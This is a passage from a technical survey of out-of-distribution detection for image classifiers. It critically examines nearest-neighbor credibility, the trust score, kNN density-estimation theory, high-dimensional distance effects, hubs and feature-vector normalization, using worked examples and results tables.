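| Network trained on | Input | Mean credibility | Mean softmax confidence |
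|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Letters A to J in computer fonts | 6% | 33% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Rotated digits | 9% | 31% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-10 photographs | 15% | 52% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | Rotated house numbers | 18% | 33% |

They conclude that credibility is better calibrated than softmax confidence on such inputs. The paper's introduction puts credibility below 10% for these inputs, but that is true only of the digit network. The rotated images still show digits, so most benchmarks would count them as familiar.

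The lower numbers do not show that credibility is the better detector, because the two quantities are on different scales. The maximum softmax probability of a ten-class network cannot fall below 10%, whereas credibility can fall to zero. Softmax confidence was also above 80% for almost all ordinary test images, so an average of 33% on letters is a steep drop. Credibility varied much more on ordinary images, at least for house numbers. When ties are rare, p-values for familiar inputs are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so about one familiar input in five has a p-value below 20%.

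The mean credibility also sets only an upper limit on the detection rate. Suppose the detector flags inputs with a credibility of 5% or less, and the letters have a mean credibility of 6%. The detector would catch none of them if every letter had a credibility of exactly 6%, but it would catch 94% if that share had a credibility of zero and the rest had 100%. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, a mean of 15% implies that the detector would miss at least one in ten.

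The means allow a rough estimate of AUROC. A familiar input has a credibility of $c$ or less with a probability of at most about $c$, so it outscores an unfamiliar input with credibility $c$ at least about $1-c$ of the time. Averaging over all the unfamiliar inputs gives an AUROC of at least about 94% for the letters and 85% for the photographs. The same calculation doesn't work for softmax confidence, which has no fixed distribution over familiar inputs. The 2018 figures are therefore decent evidence that credibility detects these unfamiliar inputs, but not that it does so better than the softmax baseline.

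Papernot and McDaniel also used credibility to check labels, searching both digit test sets for images whose predicted class had high credibility but differed from the official label. They found, among others, a handwritten 4 labeled as a 9 and a house number 5 labeled as a 1. They also designed the method to resist inputs deliberately altered to fool the classifier.

### The trust score

Another score from 2018 combines labels with distances. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, compare the distance from an input to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class. With $\hat y$ as the predicted class, the trust score is

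$$\xi(x) = \frac{\min_{c \neq \hat y} d(x, H_c)}{d(x, H_{\hat y})}$$

Here $H_c$ is the set of stored examples of class $c$, and $d(x, H_c)$ is the distance from $x$ to the closest of them. The score is above 1 exactly when the closest stored example belongs to the predicted class. To limit the influence of outliers, the full method first removes a fraction of each class, choosing the examples farthest from their own 10th-nearest neighbor in that class. This resembles the filter that Bergman and colleagues later used to clean their bank.

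Gammerman and Vovk had already described a very similar ratio. They divide the summed distances to the k nearest examples with the same label by the summed distances to the k nearest examples with other labels. For k = 1 and the predicted label, this is the reciprocal of the trust score, apart from the filtering. They use the ratio as a nonconformity measure, so it can also give a p-value with a bound on false alarms.

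Jiang and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a high trust score means that the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier and a low score means that it disagrees. The proof assumes, among other things, that an input relatively closer to the dense part of one class than to the dense part of another is more likely to belong to the first class. They note that the score may still fail to predict errors, because even the best classifier will often be wrong where classes overlap.

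Their experiments test the score on a classifier's errors on familiar inputs, not on unfamiliar inputs. On five small datasets, the trust score was consistently better than the classifier's own confidence at identifying correct and incorrect predictions. It gave little or no improvement on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and they describe the CIFAR-100 result as essentially negative. For these image datasets, they skipped the filtering step and reduced the layers' outputs to 20 dimensions, which they say made little difference to performance.

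### Agreement without closeness

The neighbors' labels and the ratio of two distances don't measure how far away the neighbors are. If every distance from an input to the bank doubled, the k-th neighbor distance would double, but the order of the neighbors, their labels and the trust score would stay the same. In the following made-up example, which uses one layer, normalized embeddings and k = 5, the classifier predicts "cat" for all three inputs.

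| Input | Labels of the five nearest | Nearest cat | Nearest dog | Trust score | $r_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a cat | 5 cats | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 0.14 |
| Aeroplane | 5 cats | 0.50 | 1.50 | 3.0 | 0.70 |
| Blurry cat or dog | 3 cats, 2 dogs | 0.10 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 0.14 |

The aeroplane has the same label count and trust score as the clear photograph, but its nearest neighbor is five times as far away, so a distance limit of 0.30 would flag it. The same limit would accept the blurry animal, which is as close to its neighbors as the clear photograph is. However, the animal's trust score near 1 and the mixed labels among its neighbors both indicate that its predicted class is doubtful.

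Calibration does not correct the aeroplane's score. When an input's neighbors all share one label, none of them disagree, so its nonconformity is zero. No calibration example can have a lower nonconformity, so the input's credibility is 100%, however far away its neighbors are.

Using several layers makes this less likely, because all the neighbors at every layer would have to agree. In a network trained on traffic signs, Papernot and McDaniel found that the neighbors of ordinary images had more varied labels at the early layers than near the output. An unfamiliar input is therefore more likely to have neighbors with mixed labels at an early layer. But ordinary images also have such neighbors there, so only an unusual amount of disagreement lowers credibility.

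The trust score also reflects distance to some extent. Normalized embeddings are at most 2 apart, so an input at a distance of 1.0 from its predicted class cannot have a trust score above 2. If familiar inputs usually score 10 or more, a threshold on the trust score will flag such an input. The threshold works less well when many familiar inputs also have low scores, as happens when classes lie close together.

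### Later tests

Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, compared both scores as detectors of unfamiliar inputs. They showed computer-font letters to a digit classifier, and house numbers and CIFAR-100 photographs to a CIFAR-10 classifier. Their own detector did better than Deep k-Nearest Neighbors and the trust score in every case. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from the class means relative to the spread of the features, did better still. But it was the only one of the four that learned from examples of unfamiliar inputs. To make the comparison fairer, Raghuram and colleagues trained it on half of the unfamiliar classes and tested all the detectors on the other half.

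This result does not count against neighbor labels as such, since the winning detector among those trained only on familiar data uses them too. It compares the labels at each layer with the mixture that is normal for the predicted class:

$$T = \sum_i k_i \log \frac{k_i}{k\,\pi_i}$$

Here $k_i$ is the number of the k neighbors with label $i$, and $\pi_i$ is the usual share of that label among neighbors of inputs with the same predicted class. A larger $T$ means a more unusual mixture. Suppose k = 10 and the neighbors of images predicted as cats are normally 80% cats, 15% dogs and 5% trucks. Eight cats and two dogs give $T = 0.6$, while eight cats and two trucks give $T = 2.8$. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors counts two disagreeing neighbors in both cases. The detector also converts the $T$ values to p-values and combines them across layers, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement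 comes from using the labels more fully.

The comparison did not include plain neighbor distance. More recent comparisons often include it but may leave out the label-based scores. For example, *CORE* (2026) compares detectors that include neighbor distance and Mahalanobis distance, but not Deep k-Nearest Neighbors or the trust score.

*Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* compares the trust score with neighbor distance, but for a different task. The researchers rotated, stretched and skewed test inputs, then used a score to search for the transformation that made each one look most familiar. They tried about twenty scores on four datasets of characters, sketches and three-dimensional shapes. Classification was most accurate with a version of neighbor distance on three datasets and with a distance to class averages on the fourth, and never with the trust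 score. This suggests that absolute distance is the better guide to what looks familiar, but the ranking may not hold for detection, because the settings that made a score good at detecting transformed characters in this study were not the best ones for restoring them.

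## What the distance says about the density of the training data

The k-th neighbor distance depends on how crowded the bank is around an input, so it can be used to estimate probability density. The density at a point is the share of a distribution that falls in a small region around the point, divided by the region's volume. The usual theoretical argument for neighbor-distance detectors is that a large distance indicates a low density of familiar data, and unfamiliar inputs mostly occur where this density is low.

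### From distance to density

Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry (1965), in *A Nonparametric Estimate of a Multivariate Density Function*, showed how to turn the distance into a density. Most earlier methods chose the size of the region in advance and counted the points inside it. Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry chose the number of points in advance and let the data determine the size:

1. Draw a ball around the point $z$, just large enough to reach the k-th closest of the $n$ stored points. Its radius is $r_k(z)$.
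2. The ball contains k of the $n$ stored points, so take $k/n$ as its share of the whole distribution.
3. Divide this share by the ball's volume:

$$\hat p(z) = \frac{k/n}{c_d\, r_k(z)^d}$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions and $c_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius one, which is 2 on a line and $\pi$ in a plane.

The second step is equally accurate for every continuous distribution. The true share inside the ball varies from sample to sample, with an average of $k/(n+1)$ and a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{k}$ times that average, or 14% of it for k = 50. The third step treats the density as constant inside the ball, so its error depends on how large the ball is and how quickly the density changes.

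Both errors approach zero as $n$ grows, if k also grows without limit and $k/n$ shrinks to zero. Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry proved that under these conditions the estimate converges to the true density wherever that density is positive and continuous. The proof doesn't give the error for a bank of a particular size.

In the earlier example with six stored points on a circle and k = 3, the ball is an arc. The third neighbor of the input at 12 degrees is 8 degrees away, so an arc of 16 degrees holds half of the data, or 3.1% per degree. The third neighbor of the input at 50 degrees is 40 degrees away, so half of the data is spread over 80 degrees, or 0.6% per degree. Points spread evenly around the circle would give 0.28% per degree.

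For a fixed bank and a fixed k, the distance is the only part of the formula that changes from one input to another. A limit on the distance is therefore also a limit on the estimated density:

$$r_k(z) \le R \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \hat p(z) \ge \frac{k}{n\,c_d\,R^d}$$

The distance limit of 0.30 used earlier corresponds to about 1.4% per degree. Ranking inputs by distance or by estimated density gives the same order, so AUROC and FPR95 are identical. The detector also works without values for $d$ or $c_d$.

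### The theorem and its premises

A density limit is the best possible detector under one convenient assumption. As the first section explained, the best rule for detecting unfamiliar inputs compares their density at a point with that of familiar inputs. If unfamiliar inputs are equally common everywhere, only the familiar density matters. The main theoretical result of Sun and colleagues, their Theorem 6.1, uses a variant of this assumption. It has three premises:

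1. **Embeddings have length one.** They lie on the surface of a sphere in $m$ dimensions, and that surface has $m-1$ dimensions. The density estimate for familiar inputs becomes $\hat p_{\text{in}}(z) = k / (c_b\, n\, r_k(z)^{m-1})$, where $c_b$ is a constant. (This formula for the area is generally accurate only for small distances, but the area always grows with distance, so the order of inputs is right.)
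2. **The detector receives a mixture.** A share $\varepsilon$ of its inputs is unfamiliar, and the rest is familiar.
3. **Unfamiliar inputs occur evenly where familiar ones are rare.** Their density is a constant $c_0$ wherever the familiar density is below a limit $c_1$, and zero elsewhere.

Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an input is familiar:

$$P(\text{familiar} \mid z) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{in}}(z)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{in}}(z) + \varepsilon\,p_{\text{out}}(z)}$$

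The best classifier accepts the input if this probability is at least some chosen value $\beta$. Nobody knows the true densities, so Sun and colleagues replace them with estimates. They use the neighbor estimate for familiar inputs, and they define the unfamiliar density from it. It equals a constant $\hat c_0$ wherever

$$\hat p_{\text{in}}(z) < t, \qquad t = \frac{\beta\,\varepsilon\,\hat c_0}{(1-\beta)(1-\varepsilon)}$$

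and zero elsewhere. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar and $\beta$ is one half, for example, $t$ is one ninth of $\hat c_0$. The theorem states that accepting an input when its distance is at most

$$R = \left(\frac{(1-\beta)(1-\varepsilon)\,k}{\beta\,\varepsilon\,c_b\,n\,\hat c_0}\right)^{1/(m-1)}$$

is the same as accepting it when its estimated probability of being familiar is at least $\beta$.

This is correct, but it follows almost directly from the definitions. $R$ is the distance at which the estimated familiar density equals $t$. At any shorter distance the estimated unfamiliar density is zero, so the estimated probability of being familiar is 100%. At any longer distance the familiar density is below $t$, so the probability is below $\beta$.

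The same algebra would work for any other score. One could estimate the familiar density with a Gaussian model, or even let it depend only on an image's brightness, and define the unfamiliar density from that estimate in the same way. The detector would match its estimated Bayes rule just as exactly. The theorem is therefore no reason to prefer neighbor distance to another score. Sun and colleagues describe the detector in their introduction as equivalent to the Bayes optimal estimator, but the theorem proves only that it is equivalent to an estimated version.

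For the detector to be close to the true optimum, the density estimate must also be accurate, or at least rank inputs correctly, and real unfamiliar inputs must be distributed roughly as the third premise assumes. Sun and colleagues chose that premise because they had no prior information about unfamiliar inputs. But the premise describes embeddings, and a network can map many unfamiliar images to regions where familiar embeddings are dense, as a later section shows.

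### How accurate the estimate is

For accuracy, Sun and colleagues rely on Zhao and Lai (2020), who prove in *Analysis of KNN Density Estimation* that the expected error, added up over the region where the data lie, is at most a constant times

$$\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{1/d} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

For normalized embeddings, Sun and colleagues set $d = m-1$. The first term reflects the size of the ball, and the second reflects chance variation in the ball's share of the data.

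In their ImageNet experiment, k was 1,000 and the bank held about 1.28 million embeddings of 2,048 numbers each. The second term is then only 0.03, but the first is $(1{,}000/1{,}280{,}000)^{1/2047}$, or about 0.997. More data hardly lowers the bound, because the first term equals 1 when the bank holds 1,000 images and enlarging the bank to 1.28 million reduces it by only 0.3%. Halving it would take about $10^{619}$ images. The 0.997 does not mean that the error is 99.7%, because the bound also includes an unknown constant.

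Another density estimator would not solve the problem. Zhao and Lai also prove that, under the same assumptions, the worst-case error of any estimator is at least of order $n^{-1/(d+2)}$, and that the neighbor estimate achieves this rate with a suitable k. For the ImageNet bank, $n^{-1/(d+2)}$ is 0.993. A better guarantee needs stronger assumptions about the data, such as a particular shape for the distribution or a lower dimension.

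The assumptions also fit detection poorly. The bound requires the familiar density to stay above some positive minimum wherever the data lie, but a detector has to judge inputs where this density is close to zero. There the ball has to grow until it reaches k stored points, so the estimate averages over a large region whose density may differ greatly from the density at its center. For distributions with endless tails, such as a Gaussian, Zhao and Lai show that the total error of the plain estimate is infinite, because the estimate falls too slowly far from the data. Normalized embeddings have no endless tail, but the averaging problem remains wherever familiar embeddings are sparse.

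### When all distances are nearly the same

A second objection concerns the distances themselves. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved that under broad conditions the nearest and farthest stored points end up almost equally far from a query as the number of dimensions grows. Let $D$ be the distance from a random query to a random stored point. If, for some fixed power $p$, the variance of $D^p$ divided by its squared mean tends to zero, then

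$$P\bigl[D_{\max} \le (1+\delta)\,D_{\min}\bigr] \to 1 \quad \text{for every } \delta > 0$$

The condition holds when the coordinates are independent and identically distributed, and also in some cases where they are all correlated. The squared distance is a sum with one term per coordinate. In the independent case, its mean grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, but its spread grows only with the square root of that number.

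The farthest point becomes much closer to the nearest, in relative terms, as dimensions are added. In simulations with one million uniformly distributed points, Beyer and colleagues found that the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20 dimensions.

This is a serious problem for a search engine, which must find the items most similar to one query. A detector instead compares the distances of different inputs. Suppose a familiar input has a k-th neighbor distance of 0.3, while an unfamiliar one is between 1.35 and 1.45 from every stored embedding. It is almost meaningless to ask which embedding is nearest to the unfamiliar input, but a detector with any sensible distance limit will flag that input.

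Beyer and colleagues describe a similar exception. If the data form tight clusters, a query inside one is clearly closer to that cluster than to the others, but for a query outside every cluster, the choice of nearest cluster may be arbitrary. This would be ideal for a detector, provided that familiar inputs fall inside the clusters and unfamiliar ones fall outside.

High dimension can even make detection easier, depending on how many coordinates differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In a made-up example, each embedding consists of 512 independent, normally distributed numbers and is not normalized. For familiar inputs, every number has a standard deviation of 1. For unfamiliar inputs, the standard deviation is 1.5 in either all the coordinates or just ten of them.

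| New input | Typical distance to a stored embedding | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 32.0 | 1.0 |
| Unfamiliar, differs in all 512 coordinates | 40.8 | 1.3 |
| Unfamiliar, differs in 10 coordinates | 32.2 | 1.0 |

The distances within each row are similar, as the theorem predicts, but the first two rows are easy to tell apart because each of the 512 coordinates adds a little to the gap between them. In the third row, 502 coordinates add only noise, which hides the difference in the other ten. The share of irrelevant dimensions is thus a bigger problem than the total number of dimensions.

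Detection also requires only the right order of densities, not accurate values. If one input's k-th neighbor distance is twice another's, the formula makes its density about 33,000 times lower in 15 dimensions, and lower by a factor with 154 digits in 511 dimensions. The second figure is not credible, but the same input ranks as less familiar in both cases. Inaccurate density estimates can therefore still be useful for detection if their order is right. The error bound is too weak to establish that, so the evidence has to come from tests on real inputs.

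### The dimension of the embeddings

The other common reply is that embeddings do not fill the space they are in. If they lie near a curved surface with few dimensions, the number of neighbors grows with distance as it would in a space with that many dimensions. The surface's dimension is called the intrinsic dimension of the data. In another simulation, Beyer and colleagues placed all the points on a plane inside a space of up to 100 dimensions, and the contrast between near and far points stayed about as high as in two dimensions.

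The TwoNN method estimates the intrinsic dimension $d$ from the ratio of a point's second-neighbor distance to its first-neighbor distance. If the density is locally constant, this ratio exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-d}$, so its median is $2^{1/d}$, which is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.05 in 15 and 1.001 in 768. With this method, *Twins* (2026) reports an intrinsic dimension of about 15 for the 768-number features of SigLIP, a pretrained image encoder. *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations* (Gong, Boddeti and Jain, 2018) reports 19 for the 512-number features of a ResNet image network and 16 for those of a face-recognition network.

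These figures improve the error bound but do not make it small. With the ImageNet bank and k = 1,000, the bound's first term is 0.62 in 15 dimensions and 0.69 in 19. Reducing it to 0.1 in 15 dimensions would take $10^{18}$ images. Low intrinsic dimension is therefore a reason to expect useful contrast between distances, but not accurate densities.

The estimates may also be too low. Gong and colleagues trained a second network to compress the 512 features to 19. Accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes fell from 83.4% to 77.0%, so either the compression was imperfect or 19 numbers are not enough.

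Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, make the stronger criticism that the estimates do not track the true dimension even in relative terms. On test data of known dimension, TwoNN and a related estimator gave results that were too low, and the gap grew drastically as the true dimension rose. They also prove that the true dimension cannot increase from one layer to the next in a network whose layers stretch distances by at most a fixed factor, which covers most designs. Yet the estimates usually increase in the early layers.

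This undermines the claim that embeddings really lie on a surface of 15 or 19 dimensions, but it is arguably less of a problem for using these figures in neighbor search. The proof concerns the dimension at vanishingly small distances, while a detector uses the distances found in a finite bank. TwoNN measures how crowding changes at roughly those distances, so a low estimate may still mean that near points can be told apart from far ones.

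### Hubs

In high dimensions, a few stored points are among the k nearest neighbors of very many others, and many are among the neighbors of none. *GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) calls these points hubs and antihubs, and reports finding them in the embedding spaces commonly used to evaluate image generators. One can measure the effect by counting how often each point appears among the k nearest neighbors of the others. The average count is always k, however uneven the counts are.

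Hubs arise because the data is unevenly dense. A point's nearest neighbors tend to lie on its denser side, so points in the densest regions are most often the nearest neighbors of others. Salvy and colleagues show that points distributed evenly over a sphere have no hubs, even in high dimensions. Real embeddings are not distributed evenly, and projecting them onto a sphere does not remove the hubs. Enlarging the bank does not remove them either, because the unevenness is part of the distribution.

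Uneven density can lead a detector to accept an input from a region with no training data. Suppose each normalized embedding combines a direction common to all familiar inputs with an individual direction, and the individual directions are at right angles to the common one and to each other. If the cosine similarity between any two familiar embeddings is 0.25, they are 1.22 apart. Each has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the common direction and is 1.00 away from it. An unfamiliar input whose embedding lies in the common direction would be closer to every stored embedding than they are to one another, so the detector would rate it as more familiar than any real familiar input.

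Salvy and colleagues built a test that produces the same kind of error. They drew real and generated points from spheres that do not overlap, and in high dimensions the generated points were closer to the real points than the real points were to each other. Their work is about judging generated images, so it doesn't measure how many unfamiliar inputs a detector misses for this reason.

The usual corrections divide each distance by the typical neighbor distances around the two points. This is similar to the local outlier factor, which did much worse than plain neighbor distance in Sun and colleagues' comparison. A correction that makes neighbor relations more symmetric may therefore make detection worse.

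### Subspace Nearest Neighbor

Ghosal, Sun and Li (2024), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, try to reduce the influence of irrelevant coordinates by changing how the network learns. An ordinary classifier computes the logit of a class by multiplying each coordinate of the embedding by a weight and adding up all the products. Their method, Subspace Nearest Neighbor, adds up only the $s$ largest products:

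$$f_c(x) = \max_{R \in \{0,1\}^m,\ \sum_j R_j = s}\ \sum_{j=1}^{m} R_j\, w_{c,j}\, h_j(x)$$

Here $h_j(x)$ is the $j$-th coordinate of the embedding, $w_{c,j}$ is its weight for class $c$, and $R$ marks the selected coordinates. If the products for "cat" are 2, 0.6, 0.5 and −1, the ordinary logit is 2.1, and the logit with $s = 2$ is 2.6. The selection can differ between classes and between images. The rest of the training is standard, and detection uses the k-th neighbor distance between full, normalized embeddings. The method requires a specially trained network, so it is not a post-hoc detector.

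Ghosal and colleagues support the method with a theorem about the gap between the average estimated density in a dense region and in a sparse region:

$$\hat\Delta(m) \ge \Delta(m) - O\!\left(\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{1/m} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\right)$$

$\Delta(m)$ is the true gap and $\hat\Delta(m)$ is the estimated gap. The subtracted term grows with $m$, and the paper gives this as a reason to use fewer dimensions. It adds that too few would lose information and shrink the true gap.

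The theorem is weak support, because a lower bound on the gap can get worse without the gap itself shrinking. The change is also small for the network in the main experiment, which has 342-number embeddings. With k = 20 and 50,000 training images, using a quarter of the coordinates lowers $(k/n)^{1/m}$ only from 0.98 to 0.91. The proof also averages over familiar inputs in both regions, so its sparse region contains unusual familiar inputs, not unfamiliar ones.

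The experiments are more persuasive. Ghosal and colleagues compared neighbor distance on ordinary networks with neighbor distance on networks trained by their method.

| Network and familiar data | Unfamiliar data | FPR95, ordinary | FPR95, subspace | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-101, CIFAR-100 | Average of six sets | 47.21 | 31.25 | 85.27 | 90.76 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | Average of several sets | 53.05 | 46.01 | 83.61 | 86.54 |
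| DenseNet-101, CIFAR-10 | Average of six far sets | 18.50 | 14.99 | 96.36 | 97.15 |
| DenseNet-101, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (near) | 58.34 | 50.10 | 87.90 | 89.80 |

Classification accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose slightly for both networks. The 16-point drop in FPR95 in the first row is the largest of the four, but the same method lowered FPR95 by only 7 points on ResNet-50.

Part of the improvement may come from the choice of k. Ghosal and colleagues tuned k and the share of coordinates together, using random-noise images as stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs, and chose k = 20 for CIFAR-100. For the ordinary network, they kept k = 200, which Sun and colleagues had chosen in a different experiment.

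Which coordinates are selected seems to matter. When Ghosal and colleagues selected coordinates at random during training, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 42.21%, and AUROC was about the same as for the ordinary network. Selecting the least relevant coordinates raised FPR95 to 63.96%. These results fit the idea that irrelevant coordinates obscure differences in distance, but changing the selection rule during training also changes the features. Training with the most relevant coordinates helped Mahalanobis distance much less, lowering its FPR95 on CIFAR-100 only from 56.93% to 55.05%.

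## Why the length of the feature vector is discarded

Two embeddings can differ in direction, length or both. Sun and colleagues divide every embedding by its length before searching for neighbors, so only differences in direction affect the distance. This step takes one line of code, but without it, the detector for one network went from useful to worse than chance.

### How length distorts the distance

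Let $\theta$ be the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$. Their squared Euclidean distance is

$$\lVert u-v\rVert^2 = \lVert u\rVert^2 + \lVert v\rVert^2 - 2\lVert u\rVert\lVert v\rVert\cos\theta = \bigl(\lVert u\rVert-\lVert v\rVert\bigr)^2 + 2\lVert u\rVert\lVert v\rVert(1-\cos\theta)$$

The first term on the right is the squared difference between the two lengths. The second is a factor that depends on the angle, multiplied by both lengths, so the same angle gives a larger distance between long vectors than between short ones. Two vectors of length 30 at an angle of 10 degrees are 5.2 apart, while two of length 6 at the same angle are 1.0 apart. If both lengths are one, the formula reduces to the $2-2\cos\theta$ given earlier, which depends only on the angle.

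Differences in vector length can make an unfamiliar input score as more familiar than a familiar one. Suppose k is 1 and the bank holds two vectors that point in the same direction, with lengths of 30 and 6. A familiar input has a vector of length 35 that points 10 degrees away from them, and an unfamiliar input has a vector of length 4 that points 60 degrees away. The familiar input is about 7.5 from its nearest neighbor, while the unfamiliar input is only about 5.3 from its own. If every vector is first scaled to length 1, the distances become about 0.17 for the familiar input and 1 for the unfamiliar one, which is the correct order.

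| Input | Distance to the long stored vector | Distance to the short stored vector | Nearest, raw | Nearest, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar (length 35, 10°) | 7.5 | 29.1 | 7.5 | 0.17 |
| Unfamiliar (length 4, 60°) | 28.2 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 1.00 |

The unfamiliar input has the smaller raw distance, so it looks more familiar, even though its direction is much further off. This happens because its vector is short. Whatever its direction, its raw k-th neighbor distance is at most its own length plus the length of the k-th shortest stored vector, which here is 4 + 6 = 10. A detector that has to allow distances above 10 to accept 95% of familiar inputs will accept this input too.

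This problem does not arise when unfamiliar inputs have long vectors. With a length of 40 instead of 4, the unfamiliar input would have a raw distance of 36.1, and the order would be right. Normalization does not change the order if all vectors have the same length, because every raw distance is then the normalized distance times that length. The benefit of normalization depends on how much lengths vary and on which inputs have the short vectors.

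### The ablation on ImageNet

Sun and colleagues ran their detector with and without normalization on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with a supervised contrastive loss. Normalization lowered the average FPR95 by 61.05 percentage points, to 38.47%. Without it, the detector must have accepted about 99.5% of unfamiliar images, compared with 95% for random guessing. Familiar images had longer vectors than unfamiliar ones in this network, so their raw neighbor distances could be large, as in the example above.

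This result comes from a single network, probably an extreme one. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested normalization on 44 ImageNet networks, although with a Gaussian score, which the next section covers. Normalization lowered FPR95 by 7.6 points on average. The largest improvement was 51 points, on a ResNet-50 trained with supervised contrastive loss, and the next largest was 17. A Gaussian score doesn't respond to length exactly as neighbor distance does, but the pattern suggests that most networks would gain much less than 61 points.

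The evidence from other networks is less precise. Sun and colleagues say that plain neighbor distance performs poorly on the embeddings of a standard classifier, but give no figure. But the DN2 detector of Bergman and colleagues worked well on unnormalized embeddings from a network trained on ImageNet, so plain distance does not always fail.

Normalization also helps at least one other kind of density estimate. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) fits a flexible density model to the embeddings and reports that normalizing them first substantially improved the detection of inputs very unlike the training data. The paper also points out that a perfect photograph of a cat may have an unusually long vector, which could lead a density model to flag it even though its content is familiar.

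### Are the vectors of unfamiliar inputs shorter?

There is good reason to expect shorter vectors for unfamiliar inputs. Apart from a constant, each logit is the dot product of the embedding and a set of class weights, so doubling the embedding's length doubles every logit. Logits of (2, 1, 0) give the first class a softmax share of 67%, and logits of (4, 2, 0) give it 87%. Once a network classifies a training image correctly, lengthening the image's vector can therefore reduce the training loss further. Training does not lengthen the vectors of unfamiliar images in the same way.

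*Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) relies on this and uses the length of the output from one block of layers as the familiarity score. To choose the block without real unfamiliar images, the method creates artificial ones from the training images and picks the block with the largest ratio between the lengths for the training images and those for the artificial images.

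Müller and Hein found that the pattern does not hold in general. They compared vector lengths in a range of public ImageNet networks, with and without pretraining on other data. Natural photographs from the hand-checked NINCO set tended to have longer vectors than ImageNet photographs, while artificial images, such as noise, often had shorter ones. They suggest that images with little variation, such as a plain black square, produce weak activations and hence short vectors. *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) had reported shorter vectors, which Müller and Hein attribute mostly to its use of simple, heavily over-trained networks.

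The training argument can still be correct within limits. A photograph of an unknown animal, unlike a blank image, may contain plenty of fur, eyes and ears. The network has learned to respond strongly to these features, so the photograph can have a long vector without belonging to any training class.

A detector based on length alone will miss many natural photographs if it flags short vectors, and will miss noise if it flags long ones. Lengths also vary a lot within each group. Müller and Hein report that in one SwinV2 network, a large fraction of the NINCO images have comparatively short vectors.

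### When normalization discards useful evidence

Length is sometimes the only sign that an input is unfamiliar. In the earlier example, suppose a nearly blank image has a vector of length 4 that points 10 degrees away from the stored vectors. Its normalized distance is 0.17, the same as the familiar input's, so no threshold on normalized distance can separate the two.

Keeping the lengths would not necessarily help. The blank image's raw distance to the short stored vector is 2.2, well below the familiar input's 7.5, so the image would look even more familiar than before. If the bank held only the long vector, the raw distance would be 26.1 and the detector could flag the image. Keeping length in the distance helps only when nearly all familiar vectors are long. It is safer to use length as a separate score, or to use a score based on the logits, such as the energy score, which already depends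 on length.

Some researchers train networks to make length more informative. According to Müller and Hein, two groups independently proposed in 2024 training a classifier on normalized embeddings and then using each embedding's length before normalization as the score. Lengthening an embedding does not reduce this network's training loss, so the length may better reflect how strongly an input activates the learned features.

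*Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shortens vectors directly. It fine-tunes a network on features from the background regions of training images, which stand in for unfamiliar content, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{|S|}\max\bigl(\lVert z_i\rVert_2-\mu,\ 0\bigr)$$

Here $S$ is the set of background feature vectors and $\mu$ is the greatest length allowed without a penalty. If $\mu$ is 3, a vector of length 5 adds 2 to the sum and a vector of length 2 adds nothing. After this fine-tuning, real unfamiliar images also had significantly shorter vectors. *BootOOD* (2025) also trains a network to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs purely by length, using synthetic examples of unfamiliar inputs.

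Normalized neighbor distance cannot use this information. On networks trained in these ways, a length score should supplement or replace it.

### Partial normalization

Normalization does not have to be all or nothing. Dividing a vector by a power of its length,

$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert^{\beta}}$$

leaves its direction unchanged and gives it a new length of $\lVert z\rVert^{1-\beta}$. The vector stays as it was if $\beta = 0$ and gets a length of one if $\beta = 1$. For the two inputs in the first example, an exponent of 0.5 is already enough to correct the order:

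| Exponent $\beta$ | Distance of the familiar input | Distance of the unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.54 | 5.29 |
| 0.5 | 1.08 | 2.26 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 1.00 |

Two recent papers test intermediate exponents, but not for neighbor distance. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) tests them with a Gaussian score on 12 ImageNet networks. Average FPR95 was 37.2% without normalization and 36.0% with full normalization. Choosing an exponent for each network from familiar data lowered it only to 35.3%. The best exponent varied widely between networks and test sets and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates differences in length.

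Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) found a far larger effect for some of the scores they tested in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*. On CIFAR-10, full and partial normalization gave similar improvements. On ImageNet-200, full normalization greatly reduced the performance of every score in the following table except maximum softmax probability. ReAct caps unusually large coordinates of the embedding before computing the energy score, and FOLD, the paper's own method, measures how sharply the energy function curves around the embedding. The figures are AUROC in percent.

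| Score on ImageNet-200 | No normalization | Partial | Full |
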